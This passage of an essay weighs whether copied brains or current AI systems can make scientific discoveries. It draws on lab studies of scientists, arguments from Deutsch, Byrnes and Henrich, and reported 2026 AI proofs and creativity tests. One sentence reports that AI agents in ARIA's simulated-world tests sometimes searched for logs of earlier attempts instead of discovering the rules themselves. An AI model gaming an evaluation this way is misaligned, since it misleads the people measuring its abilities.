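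In 16 taped meetings, the scientists used 99 analogies. Only two came from outside biology, and they used both to explain a point to colleagues. The scientists usually formed new hypotheses by comparing one organism with another, rather than through the distant analogies common in popular accounts of discovery, such as Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. Someone who wanted to know what a gene in the malaria parasite does, for example, might look at a similar gene in clams. In 31 of the 57 comparisons between organisms, the scientists had found the match by searching a computer database of gene sequences, so more than half of these analogies depended on an external tool as well as the scientists' own brains.

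The scientists were also often wrong about what would happen. Dunbar and a student, Lisa Baker, examined four meetings of one laboratory, which covered 40 results that the scientists had expectations about, and 18 of those results were surprises. The group had 176 exchanges about the 18 surprises and 23 about the other 22 results. Ten of the surprises contradicted the presenter's hypothesis, and eight of those ten led to a new one. However, the scientists ignored some surprises, mainly when a project had just begun and the result didn't threaten a central assumption of the field. In recordings made over six years, more than half of the experiments produced something unexpected, according to Times Higher Education.

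Much of the criticism came from colleagues. At one talk about HIV, the presenter drew 11 general conclusions from the data, and the rest of the group narrowed, widened, replaced or rejected seven of them. In about 30% of the inferences in that laboratory, one scientist supplied one premise and a colleague supplied another.

Dunbar even recorded a discovery as it happened. A researcher was studying two autoimmune diseases in hamsters, one of the heart and one of the joints. The researcher had found the immune cells behind each disease in both places, though everyone had assumed that they went only to the organ they attacked. The director of the laboratory asked how that could happen, and the researcher didn't know. The director then asked a narrower question, which was what the two kinds of cell had in common that would let them in. The researcher remembered a colleague's experiments and suggested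 a chemical feature that both might share. Others built on this until they had an explanation, noticed that it didn't account for some of the results, and tried again. They had previously assumed a single mechanism but ended up with two, one that gets the cells into an organ and another that starts the disease.

Over the next nine months, Dunbar asked the researcher four times how the discovery had happened. The researcher never recalled the analogies, or that the group had reasoned together. If such forgetting is common, some famous stories of lone flashes of insight probably leave out most of what happened.

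Dunbar concludes that no single mental process produces discoveries, and that the scientists made their breakthroughs with the same kinds of thinking they used every day. This is a good reply to the critics, because if discovery needs no special faculty, a copied cortex that could remember, compare, infer and argue might already be able to make discoveries, as long as it had someone to argue with.

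Dunbar chose laboratories that were already famous for their discoveries and didn't compare them with less successful ones, so we can't tell which of their habits caused the success. The tapes also capture only what people said aloud.

### Students and surprises

Psychologists have found that people without scientific training are much worse at responding to surprises. In a task from 1960, the experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule, and participants suggest other triples to find out what it is. Many guess "even numbers that go up by two" and become more confident each time the experimenter says yes to a triple like 8, 10, 12. The rule is usually just "increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it follows the real rule but not the guess.

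Dunbar also built a simulated genetics laboratory, which Global Cognition describes as a game in which students play biologists and try to figure out how certain genes work. The students tended to pursue their original goal and ignore unexpected results until they had seen many of them. Dunbar suggests that working scientists do better because years of failed predictions have taught them how to deal with unexpected results.

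If so, scientific ability is partly a habit that people learn on the job. A copy of one experienced scientist's brain might include that habit if it preserved the strengths of the synapses, but a copy of the species plan would have to learn it.

### Before and after the experiment

Much less is known about how scientists choose problems. Dunbar thinks the choice of problems set the four laboratories apart. Their leaders picked difficult topics for which few techniques existed, while also running some safer experiments. Their willingness to take risks doesn't explain how scientists recognise which risks are worth taking.

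Historical cases suggest that convictions can help scientists make discoveries. *LLMs can't jump* (2026), by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, discusses discoveries that people made with very little data, and Ian Leslie takes up its argument in his newsletter, The Ruffian. Johannes Kepler had a mystical belief in the importance of the sun. Michael Faraday believed that God had made nature orderly, so forces that looked separate should have an underlying unity. Both convictions led to searches that the evidence alone would not have suggested. But we mostly remember the people whose convictions turned out to be useful, and many others must have spent their lives looking for a unity that didn't exist.

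Acceptance can take a long time too, and no brain, natural or copied, can achieve it alone, because it requires other people to change their minds. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, went on believing in the ether. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel by exactly enough to hide the effect. Eighteen years after the experiment, Albert Einstein's special relativity offered a way to do without the ether.

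### Deutsch's missing theory

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that building a machine with general intelligence will require a breakthrough in philosophy. The argument of Deutsch's *Creative blocks* (2012) goes roughly like this:

1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as one likes. Artificial general intelligence must therefore be possible.
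2. What makes people special is that they create new explanations.
3. Programmers normally start from a specification of what a program should output. Nobody can specify a new explanation in advance, because anyone who could do so would already have it.
4. Programmers therefore need a theory of how minds create explanations, and nobody has one.

The second and third steps rely on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientific theories are guesses, and that evidence can count against a guess but can't supply one. Deutsch still held this view in a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), which argues for leaving an artificial mind free to make its own conjectures.

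Deutsch's argument gives no reason to think that a faithful copy of a brain would fail. Its first step implies that a detailed enough simulation would create explanations just as the original does. Nobody would have to understand how the brain does this or write a specification, because the brain itself would be the model.

The argument does count against copying only the topology, because anyone who leaves details out, unlike someone who copies everything, needs to know which ones matter. According to Deutsch, we have no theory of which features of a brain allow it to create explanations, so nobody can be confident that the table of connections contains them. This is a reason to doubt that such a copy would work, but it doesn't prove that it would fail. Builders could still make one, give it a learning rule and an education, and see whether it created any explanations.

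They might also succeed without a theory. Evolution produced minds that create explanations without being guided by any philosophy. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that nobody was any better at programming a machine to create explanations than Alan Turing would have been (Oxford Martin School, 2012). That claim is very hard to defend now that AI systems have solved famous open problems. Deutsch could reply that solving a problem someone else has stated isn't the same as creating an explanation, and the proofs of 2026 don't settle whether he would be right.

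### One brain design

Byrnes, who favours copying the cortex's learning algorithm, thinks a machine would need much less. He argues that evolution didn't have time to change much between chimpanzees and people, yet people invented farming, science, computers and rockets without any further change to the brain's design. In his view, people can't have evolved a special ability to do particle physics, so a general ability to learn must be enough.

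This is a convincing argument against an innate science faculty, but the same history shows that the brain design wasn't enough by itself. Our species is about 300,000 years old, farming about 12,000, and modern experimental science about 400. People with much the same brains therefore lived without farming for about 96% of our species' history, and without modern science for more than 99.8% of it.

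The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe most of their achievements to accumulated culture. Individuals copy what others know, sometimes improve it slightly, and pass it on, so large and well-connected groups develop tools that no member could have invented alone. Henrich's best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its small population seems to have lost some of its ancestors' technologies, such as bone tools. Archaeologists dispute whether isolation caused the loss.

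In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and argues that people get many of their ways of thinking from culture, as well as their tools and facts. Reading is the clearest case. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution can't have built a circuit for reading it, but people who learn to read develop a patch of cortex that responds strongly to written words. Heyes thinks imitation and the ability to understand other minds develop in a similar way, though this claim is much more controversial.

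A reader objected to Byrnes that a human brain is useless for science without years of training by adults. The reader knew of brilliant people with little schooling, but of none who had grown up without human company. Byrnes replied that curious people with access to a library will teach themselves mathematics or engineering, and also mentioned Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created although nobody around them used a grammatical sign language.

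The sign language is impressive evidence of what children's brains can do. But it emerged after schools had brought many deaf children together, so it also fits Henrich's view that groups invent things that individuals can't. A library also contains an enormous amount of culture.

A better reply, from Byrnes, is that a future programmer could supply all this fairly easily. A learning machine might need only some simulated worlds to move around in and access to the internet. People have already written down much of what they know, so a machine wouldn't have to wait 300,000 years. If Byrnes is right, the need for culture is no great obstacle to copying the cortex. But that need does make it harder to credit the wiring for any success, because a quite different network might do just as well with the same resources.

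### Discoveries without a cortex

AI companies have more or less run that experiment. They took networks not modelled on a map of the cortex and trained them on a vast amount of human writing. In 2026, the resulting systems began to solve famous problems.

In May, AI refuted a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier, according to Zhang Jiaxin's (张佳欣) *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?", 2026), which draws on a feature in *Nature*. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿) reports in *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026) that by late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had written a three-page proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for about half a century. It also reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had helped mathematicians find a short counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian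 conjecture.

Larger results followed. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers using nearly identical formulas. The determinant takes relatively few additions and multiplications, but the proofs show that the number of steps for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial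 in the size of the table. Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

In each case, people chose the problem and stated it precisely. The machines then did much of the proposing and testing, and for the two largest results, proof-checking software did much of the criticism. The origin of the Navier–Stokes method is disputed. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute bears on whether the machines found the approach themselves.

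Some of the ideas seem to have been new. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told *Nature* that the Erdős result was a real conceptual advance. According to Zhang, Mullainathan said the AI had introduced some small new abstractions and had not simply searched by brute force. But he added that it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, which he doesn't consider comparable to Einstein's leaps. Most working scientists never make leaps like Einstein's either.

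On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, used *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* to criticise the race to solve famous problems. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving a problem is only a proxy for what mathematicians want, which is to understand. A correct proof may leave people no wiser about why the theorem is true or what to ask next.

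These results strongly weaken the claim that human-level intelligence requires cortical topology. A machine that is not brain-like has now found a deep new proof, so defenders of the claim can no longer say, as they could before 2026, that only a brain-like machine ever would. They can still point to the parts of science that machines have yet to master, but they then need a reason to think that machines fall short there because they lack cortical wiring.

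### Rediscovering relativity

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for the more creative part of science. He suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that if it can, "that would be AGI".

Zahavy had argued a few weeks earlier that language models would fail at this kind of task. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as in calculating where a planet will be next week. Induction finds a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have worked out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but is "structurally incapable"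 of proposing them. Einstein had too little data for induction, and nobody can deduce a starting assumption, so he needed abduction.

In Zahavy's central example, someone in a closed lift drops an apple, and it falls to the floor. It might fall because the lift is standing on a planet, or because a rocket is accelerating the lift upwards through empty space. Nobody inside can tell the difference. Einstein thought of this equivalence between gravity and acceleration in 1907, and it became the basis of general relativity.

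Einstein had also published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration before 1911, so a model with Hassabis's cutoff could have learned it from its training data. The model would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and time and the equations that govern them, which took Einstein until 1915. But it could pass Hassabis's test without making the leap that Zahavy considers most important.

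Independent researchers have tried something similar with earlier cutoffs. Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it clues that might lead to quantum mechanics and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But Zhang reports that it mostly imitated the style of old physics books without connecting the facts. Hla also gave it the thought experiment with the lift, so even if the model had succeeded there, a human would have done the hardest step.

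Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1931. Their announcement, *Introducing talkie*, describes it as the largest historical model they know of, with 13 billion adjustable numbers and 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. According to Zhang, the model still sometimes correctly answers questions about the 1950s. Some old documents have the wrong date, and digitising them introduced errors. If a model seems to have rediscovered an idea, its training text may therefore have contained that idea.

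These failures are weak evidence about what the best AI systems could do. The historical models are small and were trained on far less text than a current model, and nobody has published an attempt with a frontier system trained from scratch on old text. General relativity is also too high a bar for human-level intelligence, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed to come up with it.

A fairer version of the test would use several discoveries of different difficulty. *The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, proposes that developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee would then choose a past breakthrough and supply a dataset of everything known before it. Developers couldn't prepare for one famous case, although the committee would still choose the problem.

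Tests can also avoid leaks by removing familiar names or inventing a new world. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) turned landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms, so that a model would have to work out the idea again. ARIA, the British government's research agency, tests AI agents in simulated worlds whose rules they have to discover through experiments. In early runs, agents sometimes looked for logs of previous attempts when they could access them, which was easier than working out the rules (ARIA, 2026).

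A model can also predict well without understanding what it predicts. In July 2026, Mullainathan and colleagues reported trying to get a model to find Newton's law of gravity from several simulated solar systems that obeyed it. According to Zhang, the model produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong.

A wrong law can still make good predictions. Newton's law says that a star's pull weakens with the square of the distance, so a planet twice as far away is pulled a quarter as hard. Suppose a system has one planet on a circular orbit at a distance of 1, where the pull is also 1. A law that uses the cube of the distance fits that planet perfectly, because 1/1² and 1/1³ are both 1. The two laws differ only at other distances. At a distance of 2, for example, Newton's law gives 1/4 and the other gives 1/8. A scientist would want one law that worked for every system, but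 rewarding a model for predicting each orbit doesn't particularly favor such a law.

### Judging what is worth doing

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

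These weaknesses are mostly in the steps that a proof checker can't help with. The historian Benjamin Breen has used the newest models on problems such as decoding seventeenth-century letters. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he similarly writes that the models do best when experts have already identified a set of problems, the evidence is available digitally, and someone can clearly prove or disprove an answer. Much of science doesn't meet these conditions. No quick check can show whether a question is worth five years of work, or whether a new concept will still be useful in fifty years.

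AI models are still worse than competent scientists at choosing problems and judging results. Because people do both with a cortex, a defender of cortical topology can cite this gap as evidence. But scientists also have years of apprenticeship and colleagues who tell them when an idea is bad. Models, meanwhile, are rewarded in training for answers that someone can check, which could easily explain the same weaknesses.

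Even researchers who think current AI lacks something essential propose remedies other than copying the cortex. Zahavy wants models that can simulate the physical world consistently, so that they can run thought experiments like Einstein's lift. According to Zhang, Mullainathan wants AI that combines existing knowledge with real-world data and an understanding of how to manipulate mathematical objects, and would judge its theories by their simplicity and scope as well as their predictions.
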